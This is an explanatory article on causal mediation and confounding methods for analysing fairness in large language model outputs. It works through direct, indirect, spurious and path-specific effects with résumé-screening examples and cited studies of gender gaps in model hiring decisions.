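# Causal mediation and confounding analysis of fairness in large language model outputs

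## What does a causal analysis of fairness ask about a language model?

Causal fairness analysis is a set of methods for working out how a protected attribute affects a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not improperly depend. Statisticians and computer scientists developed the methods for problems such as university admissions, lending and parole. They have more recently applied them to large language models, because people now use these models to screen job applicants, summarise files and recommend one person over another. When a model's outputs differ between two groups, researchers use the methods to identify which chains of causes produced the difference, since some may be acceptable and others not.

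Suppose a company has a language model score the résumés of everyone who applied for a job, and the men average four points more than the women. The model may use sex itself, so that the same résumé scores higher with a man's name at the top. It may reward years of experience, which the men have more of because more of the women took time out to raise children. Or the gap may come from age, if the company advertised in places that happened to reach older men and younger women and the model gives older applicants higher scores. Being a man doesn't make an applicant older, so in this last case sex has no effect on the score, even though the men still average four points more.

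The company's best response depends on which explanation is right. If the model uses sex itself, deleting the names would help, at least if nothing else on the page reveals the applicant's sex. Deleting them would change nothing if the model is scoring experience or age. If experience is the reason, someone has to decide whether the job needs it, which is partly a legal question. If age is the reason, the company might advertise elsewhere or ask why the model is scoring age at all.

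Recent models mostly lean the opposite way from the example. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 13 models pairs of applicant profiles for real job postings and had each model answer yes or no to a phone screen. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, answered yes more often for men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve answered yes more often for women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which looks at hiring in Japan, also found that equally qualified candidates scored slightly higher on average with a woman's name across its five models, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of them. Gao and colleagues' pairs match in age and employment history, so neither can explain a gap in their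 audit, though either could contribute to one in a real pool of applicants.

### Why comparing the groups is not enough

The commonest fairness tests are what Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, call associative: they depend only on which values turn up together, and how often. Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates. With $X$ for the protected attribute and $Y$ for the decision, it requires

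$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x_1) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x_0),$$

where the bar means "among people with". Equalized odds asks for equal selection rates among the applicants who would in fact do the job well, and again among those who would not. Predictive parity looks at the people the system selected and asks that the same share of each group turn out well.

A selection rate uses only each applicant's sex and outcome, and in the résumé example those data could look the same under every explanation. A million more applicants would make the estimate of the gap very precise but wouldn't reveal its source. A gap of zero also wouldn't show that the model treats men and women alike. If the model took four points off every man's score, and the men's extra experience added four points on average, the average scores would match, but each man would score lower than a woman with the same résumé. In *Causal Fairness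 Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) prove a related result, that forcing the gap between groups to zero while training a predictor is almost never enough to satisfy causal measures of fairness.

If the company also records experience and age, it can compare men and women who match on both. This helps a great deal, and much causal analysis ends in a calculation of this kind. But both variables are correlated with sex and with the score, and the table doesn't show that sex affects experience but not age. The analyst has to get that knowledge from outside the data.

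*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives an exact example of how bad this problem can get. It describes two worlds in which a lender or insurer wants to predict an outcome. In the driving-record world, the outcome depends on a person's group $A$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the driving record $D$ reflects the outcome with some noise. The best possible score adds the group to the record, $R = A + D$, which looks a lot like profiling. In the wealth world, the outcome depends only on wealth, which tends to be higher in one group. The best score is then wealth itself, $R = \text{wealth}$, which many people would find much less troubling.

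Hardt and colleagues then choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. In the driving-record world, the log-odds of the outcome, given what the insurer knows, are $2A + 2D$, which equals $2R$. In the wealth world, they set the log-odds to twice wealth, which is also $2R$, and give wealth the same spread within each group as the score in the driving-record world. So any test that uses only the group, the outcome and the score must give the same result in both worlds, whatever the sample size.

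In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) extend the argument by letting the analyst record other features and declare in advance which of them may acceptably carry the attribute's influence. They prove that, in general, no criterion computed from the joint distribution can determine whether the best predictor also carries that influence by some other route. The proof relies on cases that violate faithfulness, which is roughly the assumption that when two things look independent in the data, it is because a causal link is missing and not because influences happen to cancel. Where faithfulness and some further conditions hold, the data can be enough to determine the answer. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that cancellations in this field are not just coincidences, because people tune the predictors they design, sometimes specifically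 to make influences cancel.

The same difficulty arises in the most natural test, which is to check whether men and women who match on everything relevant get equal treatment. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that an analyst who finds no difference still cannot conclude that the underlying process is fair. The paper calls that result "undecidable".

### Diagrams and equations

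A causal diagram shows which variables affect which, information that the table of data lacks. Each variable is a point, with arrows to the variables it may directly affect. In the résumé example, sex and age each have arrows to experience and to the score, and experience has an arrow to the score. Only a dashed line with an arrowhead at each end connects sex and age. By convention, this means that the two variables go together for reasons outside the diagram.

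In this diagram, experience is a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Age is a confounder, which is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it, and also affects the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim call the general template, with its four kinds of variable (attribute, confounders, mediators, outcome), the standard fairness model. They also point out that including an arrow assumes very little, since an arrow from sex to the score allows for an effect but is compatible with an effect of zero. The strong assumptions are the missing arrows. Leaving out the arrow from sex to age assumes that sex does not affect age, and if that is wrong, the analysis will misclassify part of the effect of sex.

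A structural causal model fills in the diagram with equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. With $Z$ for age, $W$ for experience and $U$ for noise, the résumé example becomes

$$W \leftarrow f_W(X, Z, U_W), \qquad Y \leftarrow f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y).$$

The left-pointing arrow matters, because these are instructions for producing a value and nobody may run them backwards.

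Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the idea with graduate admissions at Berkeley, a famous case from the 1970s in which men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. In their simplified version an applicant chooses between arts ($D = 0$) and sciences ($D = 1$), and the university then decides:

$$D = 1 \text{ if } U_D < 0.5 + \lambda X, \qquad Y = 1 \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + \alpha X + \beta D.$$

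Here $X$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and each $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. We can think of $U_D$ as how strongly the applicant leans away from science, and $U_Y$ as the impression they left at interview, where lower is better. The gap in admission rates is $\alpha + \lambda\beta$.

Now set $\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.7$. The university takes no account of sex, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to the sciences, where admission is much easier, and the gap is $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. Call this the department model. Alternatively keep $\lambda$ where it is and set $\alpha = 0.14$ and $\beta = 0$. Then the university disregards the department and simply favours men, and the gap is again 0.14. Call this the direct-use model. A court that had only the 14 points could not tell which university it was dealing with. (Records of department choice would separate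 these two particular models, since under the department model men and women in the same department do equally well. The example is weaker in that respect than Hardt and colleagues' two worlds.)

### Observing a value and setting it

With equations, we can also state exactly how observing differs from acting. Observing that $X = x$ means selecting the people for whom it is already true, which gives the ordinary conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X = x)$. To set $X$ to $x$, we replace the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leave every other equation unchanged. The resulting distribution of $Y$ is written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$.

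If age explains the résumé gap, sex has no effect on the scores, even though the men in the pool score four points more than the women. Setting every applicant's sex to male would not change their ages, so it would not change their scores. If experience explains the gap, the same change would affect the scores, because the women's careers would have gone differently.

Nobody can set an applicant's sex or race, and it isn't clear what doing so would mean. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts separate the attribute from the things that signal it, such as a name or the languages someone speaks at home. An experimenter can change a name, but whether this measures the effect of sex is a separate and substantial question.

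The potential outcome $Y_x(u)$ is the outcome that person $u$ would get if $X$ were set to $x$ and that person's noise terms stayed the same. Consider a woman in the Berkeley example with $U_D = 0.6$ and $U_Y = 0.5$. Under the department model, she applies to arts, which rejects her because it admits only applicants with $U_Y$ below 0.1. Had she been a man, the threshold for choosing science would have been 0.7, so she would have applied there and got in, since science admits applicants with $U_Y$ below 0.8. Under the direct-use model, she is rejected either way, since 0.5 is above both 0.1 and 0.24. The two models have the same overall gap, but this woman's sex changes her outcome only under the department model.

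No dataset can show both of the applicant's outcomes, because she applied only once, as a woman. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that such quantities can almost never be recovered from observational data alone, so the analyst needs the assumptions in the causal diagram. The direct, indirect and spurious effects in causal fairness analysis are all differences between averages of potential outcomes.

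### What a language model does with a résumé

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. In pretraining, a developer has the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The network learns grammar and facts this way, along with whatever associations the writing contains between sex, occupations and pay. Further training, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, then teaches it to follow instructions.

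A user gives the model a prompt, such as an instruction followed by a résumé. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Gao and colleagues used this setting so that each decision would be deterministic.

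In a structural model, the network and its sampling step together serve as $f_Y$ and $U_Y$. This gives the analyst a large advantage over a court studying a university. The analyst can have the model score the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and observe both potential outcomes, at least for a change to the text. But being able to run $f_Y$ on a computer doesn't mean the analyst understands it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood.

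People also ask language models for things other than scores. When a model scores real résumés, the applicants' ages and careers are facts about the world, and the model adds only the mechanism that turns a résumé into a number. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most earlier work on causal fairness had this situation in mind, and that a generative model goes well beyond it. When a user asks for a description of a typical applicant, the model also has to supply the career, based on its own version of how sex, age and experience are related, which may not match how they are related in the real world.

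*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. She asks a model for a story about a 40-year-old person recorded as female, including education, employment status and salary. The model generates the education, so the education can itself be unfair, and it is also a mediator between sex and salary. A disparity in salaries might come from the model's use of sex when it writes the salary, or from the education it wrote earlier in the story. The analyst may want to remove the first effect and keep the second. She can also reverse the request by giving the age, degree, job and salary and asking the model to fill in the sex.

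## What are mediators and confounders, and how are their contributions calculated?

To divide a disparity among its causes, the analyst first sorts the other variables into mediators, $W$, which the protected attribute could have affected, and confounders, $Z$, which it could not. The standard fairness model has only the links in the diagram for the résumé example: arrows from $X$ and $Z$ to both $W$ and $Y$, an arrow from $W$ to $Y$, and a dashed line between $X$ and $Z$.

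Plečko and Bareinboim apply the model to courts in Broward County, Florida, which use software to predict whether people on parole will reoffend. The software classifies non-white people as high risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Race is $X$, and age and sex go into $Z$, since race causes neither. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge go into $W$, because race may well affect a person's criminal record.

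Each group can hold many variables, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within a group affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these relationships make no difference to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. However, the indirect effect then covers all the mediators together. Separating one mediator's contribution from another's requires estimating path-specific effects, which need stronger assumptions.

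### Changing the attribute along one route

The potential outcome $Y_x$ changes the attribute everywhere at once. To isolate one route, we need the attribute to have one value along that route and another value elsewhere. Take $X = 0$ for women and $X = 1$ for men, and write $W_0$ for the experience an applicant would have as a woman and $W_1$ for the experience the same applicant would have as a man. Then $Y_{1,W_0}$ is the outcome for someone whom the employer treats as a man but who has the experience of a woman's career. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used such quantities to define the natural direct and indirect effects:

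$$\text{NDE}_{0 \to 1} = E[Y_{1,W_0}] - E[Y_0], \qquad \text{NIE}_{0 \to 1} = E[Y_{0,W_1}] - E[Y_0].$$

In Pearl's hiring example, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if training gave men the same spread of qualifications as women.

The effects are "natural" because each person's mediator takes the value it would have taken anyway. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one value for everyone. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because without the drug he would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives him aspirin whether or not he takes the drug. The indirect effect has no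 controlled version, because there is no variable on the direct arrow to hold fixed.

Natural effects cover only what the attribute causes, so they can miss a disparity entirely. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires purely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires believers and non-believers at different rates, yet the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring are all zero. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore defined versions of the effects for people who actually belong to one group, and added an effect for confounding. Later papers call these $x$-specific effects. With women as the starting group, they are

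$$\text{DE}_{0 \to 1} = P(Y_{1,W_0} = 1 \mid X = 0) - P(Y_0 = 1 \mid X = 0),$$

$$\text{IE}_{1 \to 0} = P(Y_{1,W_0} = 1 \mid X = 0) - P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0),$$

$$\text{SE}_{1 \to 0} = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0) - P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 1).$$

The direct effect takes the actual women, with their own ages and careers, and changes only how the employer treats their sex. The spurious effect changes nobody's sex. It sets everyone to male and compares the people who are really women with the people who are really men, so any difference must come from something other than an effect of sex, such as age. Zhang and Bareinboim's decomposition, which they call the causal explanation formula, is

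$$\text{TV} = \text{DE}_{0 \to 1} - \text{IE}_{1 \to 0} - \text{SE}_{1 \to 0},$$

where TV, or total variation, is the observed disparity $P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1) - P(Y = 1 \mid X = 0)$. If we substitute the definitions, the middle terms cancel and leave $P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 1) - P(Y_0 = 1 \mid X = 0)$. That is the observed disparity, because the outcome a man actually gets is his outcome as a man, and likewise for women.

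The minus signs reflect the direction of the comparison. The direct effect goes from women to men, whereas the other two go from men to women. If men's longer careers help them, switching to women's careers lowers the shortlisting rate, so $\text{IE}_{1 \to 0}$ is negative and subtracting it gives a positive contribution. Plečko reports the last two effects with their signs flipped, so that the three contributions can be added together.

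### Calculating the effects

No table of applicants contains $Y_{1,W_0}$, since nobody has a woman's career and a man's treatment. Under the standard fairness model, though, an analyst can calculate its average from ordinary data:

$$P(Y_{x,W_{x'}} = 1 \mid X = x'') = \sum_{z,w} P(Y = 1 \mid x, z, w)\, P(w \mid x', z)\, P(z \mid x'').$$

The three values of the attribute can differ. Here, $x$ is the sex the employer treats the applicant as having, $x'$ is the sex whose experience is used, and $x''$ is the sex whose ages are used. When there are too many ages and levels of experience to tabulate, analysts fit statistical models to estimate the probabilities.

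Suppose a company uses a language model to shortlist applicants. $Z = 1$ means an applicant is older, and $W = 1$ means they have long experience.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are older | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share with long experience, among younger applicants | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share with long experience, among older applicants | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The probability that the model shortlists an applicant is

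$$P(Y = 1 \mid x, z, w) = 0.2 + 0.05x + 0.1z + 0.4w.$$

Overall, the share with long experience is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.32$ among women and $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$ among men. The model therefore shortlists women at a rate of $0.2 + 0.04 + 0.128 = 0.368$ and men at a rate of $0.25 + 0.06 + 0.232 = 0.542$, a disparity of 0.174.

Now give the women a man's treatment and leave their ages and careers alone. The sum has four terms, for younger applicants with short and long experience and then for older applicants with short and long experience:

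$$0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.65 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.418.$$

Changing the experience next, and then the ages, leads step by step from the women's rate to the men's.

| Treated as | With the experience of | With the ages of | Shortlisting rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | Women | 0.368 | |
| Men | Women | Women | 0.418 | 0.050 (direct) |
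| Men | Men | Women | 0.498 | 0.080 (indirect) |
| Men | Men | Men | 0.542 | 0.044 (spurious) |

In the original notation, $\text{DE}_{0 \to 1} = 0.05$, $\text{IE}_{1 \to 0} = -0.08$ and $\text{SE}_{1 \to 0} = -0.044$, so the gap is $0.05 + 0.08 + 0.044 = 0.174$. Experience accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the model's own use of sex accounts for just under a third.

The spurious effect has two parts. The model favours older applicants, which contributes $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Older applicants also have more experience, which contributes another $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.024$. So the indirect effect includes only the extra experience that men have compared with women of the same age, not the extra experience they have because they are older.

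### What the formula assumes

The formula relies on the diagram being correct. Sex must not affect age, and there must be no unrecorded common causes except those represented by the dashed line between $X$ and $Z$. The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose that women need more drive than men to build a long career, and that the language model can infer drive from a résumé but the analyst's table doesn't record it. Among applicants with long experience, the women will then have more drive on average. Comparing men and women with equal experience would make the model appear more favorable to women than it is, and could hide a preference for men.

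The data must also contain men and women at each relevant combination of age and experience. If the pool has no older women with long experience, any estimate of their shortlisting rate is a guess.

A stranger assumption, called "cross-world" independence, involves two hypothetical worlds at once. Among applicants of the same age, the experience someone would have as a woman must carry no information about how the employer would treat them as a man with some given amount of experience. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that even an experiment that randomised the mediators could not guarantee this. Pearl shows that it holds in any structural model whose noise terms are independent. Anyone who already accepts such a model therefore needs no further assumption, but experiments alone cannot check whether the independence holds.

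Even with all these assumptions, the data identify only average effects, not individual ones. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the natural and $x$-specific effects are identifiable under the standard fairness model, as are effects within an age group. The effect for one particular applicant is generally not identifiable, and neither is the probability that a woman the company rejected would have made the shortlist as a man.

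### Treating a mediator as a confounder

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who match on it and then averaging the comparisons. If the analyst matches men and women on age alone, the men are ahead by $0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.13$, which is the total effect of sex. Matching on experience as well reduces the difference to 0.05, the direct effect. It is a mistake to adjust for experience as if it were a confounder and then report 0.05 as the total effect of sex.

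The same mistake distorts the decomposition. If the analyst puts experience into $Z$, the direct effect stays at 0.05, but the indirect effect vanishes and the spurious effect rises from 0.044 to 0.124. The company could then claim that 71% of the gap is not an effect of sex, when the right figure is 25%. Putting age into $W$ causes the opposite error and makes the whole gap look like an effect of sex. The data are the same in each case, so the analyst can't use them to detect the mistake.

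This choice also affects the results of real analyses. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates these effects automatically and tries it on a standard US census dataset, with an income of $50,000 or less as the outcome. In the first analysis, education is a confounder and weekly hours are a mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are direct. In the second analysis, the confounders are native country and "relationship", a person's position in the household, while the mediators are hours and occupation. The gap is now about 17 points, and 97% of it is spurious, almost all of that due to relationship.

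Berarducci and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the disparity is mostly an artefact of confounding.

 

However, a person's sex affects whether their "relationship" value is "husband" or "wife", so relationship can't be a confounder in the standard fairness model. Treating it as one also leaves almost no men to compare with the women listed as wives. Treating education as a confounder is debatable too, since Plečko and Bareinboim give it as an example of a mediator.

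### Effects that cancel

In the shortlisting example, a penalty of 12.4 points on men would offset their extra experience and leave no gap. Effects also partly cancel in real data. Plečko compared diabetes diagnoses among Black or Hispanic respondents and white respondents in a 2023 US health survey. The direct effect was +5.7 points, and the indirect effect, through education, income, body mass index and exercise, was +2.7. The spurious effect was −5.2, because the minority respondents were younger. These add up to 3.2 points, less than the direct effect alone.

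Cancellation can also happen within a single effect. In a hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup is 20 points less likely to hire a young woman than a comparable young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than a comparable older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero, even though the company uses sex in every decision. The $x$-specific direct effect for women is 3.6 points, because the women who apply are somewhat younger than the men. Among young applicants alone, the effect is 20 points.

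Given the assumptions, a direct effect clearly different from zero shows that the company uses sex, or something affected by sex that the analyst left out. A direct effect of zero is much weaker evidence that the company uses neither.

### When the attribute and the mediator interact

In the résumé example, long experience adds 40 points to anyone's chances. If it instead adds 40 points for women and 50 for men, the shortlisting probability has an extra term, $0.1xw$. Sex and experience then interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The men's rate rises to 0.600 and the disparity to 0.232.

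The size of each contribution now depends on where the calculation starts. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, gives a second version of the decomposition that takes men as the starting group:

$$\text{TV} = \text{SE}_{0 \to 1} + \text{IE}_{0 \to 1} - \text{DE}_{1 \to 0},$$

with the direct and indirect effects now averaged over men. In the additive example, both versions give the same answer. With the interaction, they don't.

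| | Starting from women | Starting from men |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| Indirect | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Spurious | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Disparity | 0.232 | 0.232 |

The model rewards long experience more in men, and long experience is common among the men but rare among the women. If everyone's experience stayed the same, the women would therefore gain less from being treated as men than the men would lose from being treated as women.

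Direct and indirect effects measured in the same direction may not add up to the total effect. For women, the total effect of sex is 0.182. The direct effect from women to men is 0.082, and the indirect effect in the same direction, with the employer still treating everyone as a woman, is 0.080, which gives a sum of only 0.162. Pearl points out that the simple sum is right in linear models, where reversing a change just reverses the sign of its effect. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that traditional methods, such as multiplying the coefficient for sex on experience by the coefficient for experience on the outcome, assume no interaction.

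The missing 0.02 is the extra 0.1 that men get for long experience, multiplied by the extra 0.2 of applicants who would have it. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, uses a result by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele to explain that the reverse changes in Pearl's formula exist because of this interaction. If both effects go in the same direction, the total effect needs a third term:

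$$E[Y_{1,W_1} - Y_{0,W_1} - Y_{1,W_0} + Y_{0,W_0}].$$

(Plečko's paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would make the sum wrong.) The two spurious effects in the table, 0.050 and 0.044, differ for a similar reason, since the attribute's effect is larger among people with the men's ages.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's finer division of the total effect into four parts. In the example, 0.05 is the effect of sex if nobody had long experience. Another 0.032 is the extra reward that the 32% of women who already have long experience would get if they were men. Mediation alone accounts for 0.08, and the remaining 0.02 is due to mediation and interaction together.

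That last part would disappear if the model rewarded experience equally or if men and women of the same age had equal experience, so there is no arithmetic reason to blame one more than the other. Whether an analyst adds it to the direct or the indirect effect could matter a great deal if only one of the two is legally suspect, so it seems better to report it separately. Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction terms differ from zero and using the simpler decomposition if they don't, although a test on a small sample can easily miss a real interaction.

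## What is a path-specific effect, and when can it not be estimated?

A path-specific effect measures only the influence that travels along chosen paths. The indirect effect combines the influence through all the mediators, so it is of little use to someone who accepts one mediator and objects to another.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $V$ for everything else on record about the person. Then for every outcome $y$ and every other value $x'$ of the attribute,

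$$P(\hat{Y}_{x} = y \mid X = x, V = v) = P(\hat{Y}_{x'} = y \mid X = x, V = v).$$

Both sides describe the same person. To work out the right-hand side, the analyst infers the person's noise terms from their record, changes the attribute, and runs the equations again with the same noise. Anything the attribute affects changes too. For example, a woman's counterfactual résumé shows the career she would have had as a man, so changing only the name on her actual résumé does not produce it.

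Deleting a protected attribute from a model can create unfairness, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and also have more accidents. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge this group without using race. In a linear model, adding race to the regression makes the prediction fair, because the regression can then subtract the part of the car's colour that race explains.

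The simplest way to satisfy the standard is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but sometimes there are hardly any. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) consider this approach infeasible for health records because most clinical variables could be effects of the protected attribute.

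The standard also condemns decisions that many people would accept. In the Berkeley department model, the university ignores sex but still fails the standard, because sex affects which department people apply to. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argues that this path is not unfair from the university's perspective. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, discuss hiring for construction work, where sex may affect both the number of children an applicant has and the result of a strength test. They think the employer should ignore the number of children but may use the test result, though the same test would be hard to defend for accountants. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that some situations call for a path-specific version of their standard. To apply such a version, someone must first decide which paths are unfair, because the mathematics does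 not determine this.

### Changing the attribute path by path

Suppose a company scores résumés using two mediators: $M$, the applicant's years of unbroken employment, and $L$, the number of projects they have led. Chiappa works with a linear model of this shape. With made-up coefficients and no confounders, it is

$$M = 2X + \varepsilon_M, \qquad L = X + 0.5M + \varepsilon_L, \qquad Y = X + 1.5M + 2L + \varepsilon_Y,$$

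where $X$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and each $\varepsilon$ is independent noise that averages zero. Men have two more unbroken years on average, and they have led one more project than women with the same number of unbroken years. In a linear model, the contribution of a path is the product of the coefficients along it.

| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → score | 1 | 1 |
| Sex → unbroken years → score | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
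| Sex → unbroken years → projects → score | 2 × 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| Sex → projects → score | 1 × 2 | 2 |

The total effect is 8 points. If the company decides that career breaks shouldn't count against anyone in any way, the direct path and both paths through $M$ are unfair. The unfair effect is then 6 points, and the other 2 are acceptable.

Without linear equations there are no coefficients to multiply, so the general definition nests potential outcomes inside one another. Let $Y(x, m, \ell)$ be the score an applicant would get if we set their sex and both mediators. The attribute takes the value 1 along the unfair paths and 0 along the rest:

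$$\text{PSE} = E[Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(1)))] - E[Y(0, M(0), L(0, M(0)))].$$

In the first term, the applicant has the unbroken years of a man's career and the projects that a woman with those years would have led, and the company treats the applicant as a man. In the linear example without the noise, $M(1)$ is 2, the number of projects is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the score is $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$. The second term is 0.

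If the diagram has no hidden common causes and its noise terms are independent, ordinary data are enough to calculate the first term:

$$\sum_{z,m,\ell} E[Y \mid X{=}1, m, \ell, z]\, P(\ell \mid X{=}0, m, z)\, P(m \mid X{=}1, z)\, P(z).$$

Nabi and Shpitser require the average effect along the unfair paths to stay within a chosen range. Chiappa requires each person's decision to match the one they would have received if their attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. For example, a man with 5 unbroken years and 4 projects scores 16.5. With a woman's value on the unfair paths, he would have 3 unbroken years and 3 projects and would lose the point for being a man, so he would score 10.5. The correction is 6 points for every man in this model, but it could vary from person to person in a nonlinear model.

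### The recanting witness

Now suppose the company takes a different view. It mustn't penalise a career break as such, but it may reward projects, whatever allowed someone to lead them. The path from sex through unbroken years to the score is still unfair, but the path that continues through projects is now fair. The first term of the effect becomes

$$E[Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(0)))],$$

which requires one applicant to have a man's unbroken years when the company scores them and a woman's unbroken years when they were leading projects.

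In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable like $M$ a recanting witness. Such a variable lies on one of the chosen paths and also has a path to the outcome that the analyst has not chosen. They prove that when there is a recanting witness, the effect cannot in general be determined, even from the results of every possible experiment. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, experiments are enough to determine the effect.

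The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for the effect. In a hiring version, two-thirds of women and one-third of men have a career break. Applicants with a break have led no project, and all others have led one. The company rejects every applicant who has a break or no project, and rejects half of the rest at random. The effect we want is how much the break itself adds to the rejection rate when everyone keeps the project record they would have with a man's career.

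In one model, a third of people would have a break only as men and the other two-thirds only as women. Everyone has either the break they would have as a woman or the missing project they would have as a man, so the company rejects them all. In the other model, a third would have a break either way, a third only as women, and a third never. The company rejects everyone except half of the last group, so the rejection rate is 5/6. The rate for men is 2/3 in both models, so the effect of the break is 1/3 in the first and 1/6 in the second. These are the largest and smallest effects that the break rates allow.

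An analyst could rule out the first model by assuming that nobody would have a break as a man but not as a woman. The effect would then be 1/6. The assumption seems reasonable here, but it compares what would happen to the same person as a man and as a woman, and nobody can observe both.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models can avoid this problem, and the linear example does. Its effects add together, so only the average values of $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ matter, and the unfair effect under the company's new view is $1 + 3 = 4$. The effects in the proof's hiring rule do not add together, because a missing project makes no difference to someone whom the company already rejects for a break.

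One proposed solution replaces the recanting witness with a "twin", a value drawn at random from the same group's distribution. The twin's value doesn't depend on the individual's own, so the resulting effects can be identified from data, but they are not the original effects. In the hiring example, the twin version of the effect is 1/9, smaller than any value the original effect could have. Part of the total effect goes into an extra term that belongs to no single path.

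Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, simulated 320 settings in four scenarios to see how often the two versions disagree. They deliberately included settings where a path helps some people and harms others. The versions had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. If a path pushes everyone in the same direction, the signs agree. A twin effect can therefore be evidence that a path is active, but it is much weaker evidence about which path matters most.

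The analyst could also treat both paths through $M$ alike, since their combined effect is identifiable, but that would not answer the company's question. Nabi and Shpitser are more critical of an earlier proposal to delete paths from the diagram until the effect can be estimated. They call this "redefining success".

### The cross-world assumption

Even with a single mediator and no recanting witness, calculating the direct effect requires the cross-world assumption described earlier. In symbols, with $\perp$ for independence, it is

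$$Y(1, w) \perp W(0) \mid Z.$$

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that checking this assumption would require observing a person in one condition, returning everything to how it was, and then observing them in the other. This is rarely possible in medicine, and impossible when the condition is a person's sex.

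They also show that the assumption can fail without any ordinary confounding. Suppose knee surgery affects quality of life partly by changing how fast people walk. A gene damages natural knee joints, so it slows people who don't have the surgery. In people who do, it causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life but not their walking speed. The gene never directly affects both walking speed and quality of life within either group, so it doesn't confound the relationship between them. But it does make a person's walking speed without surgery related to their quality of life with surgery, so the usual formula for the direct effect can give the wrong answer.

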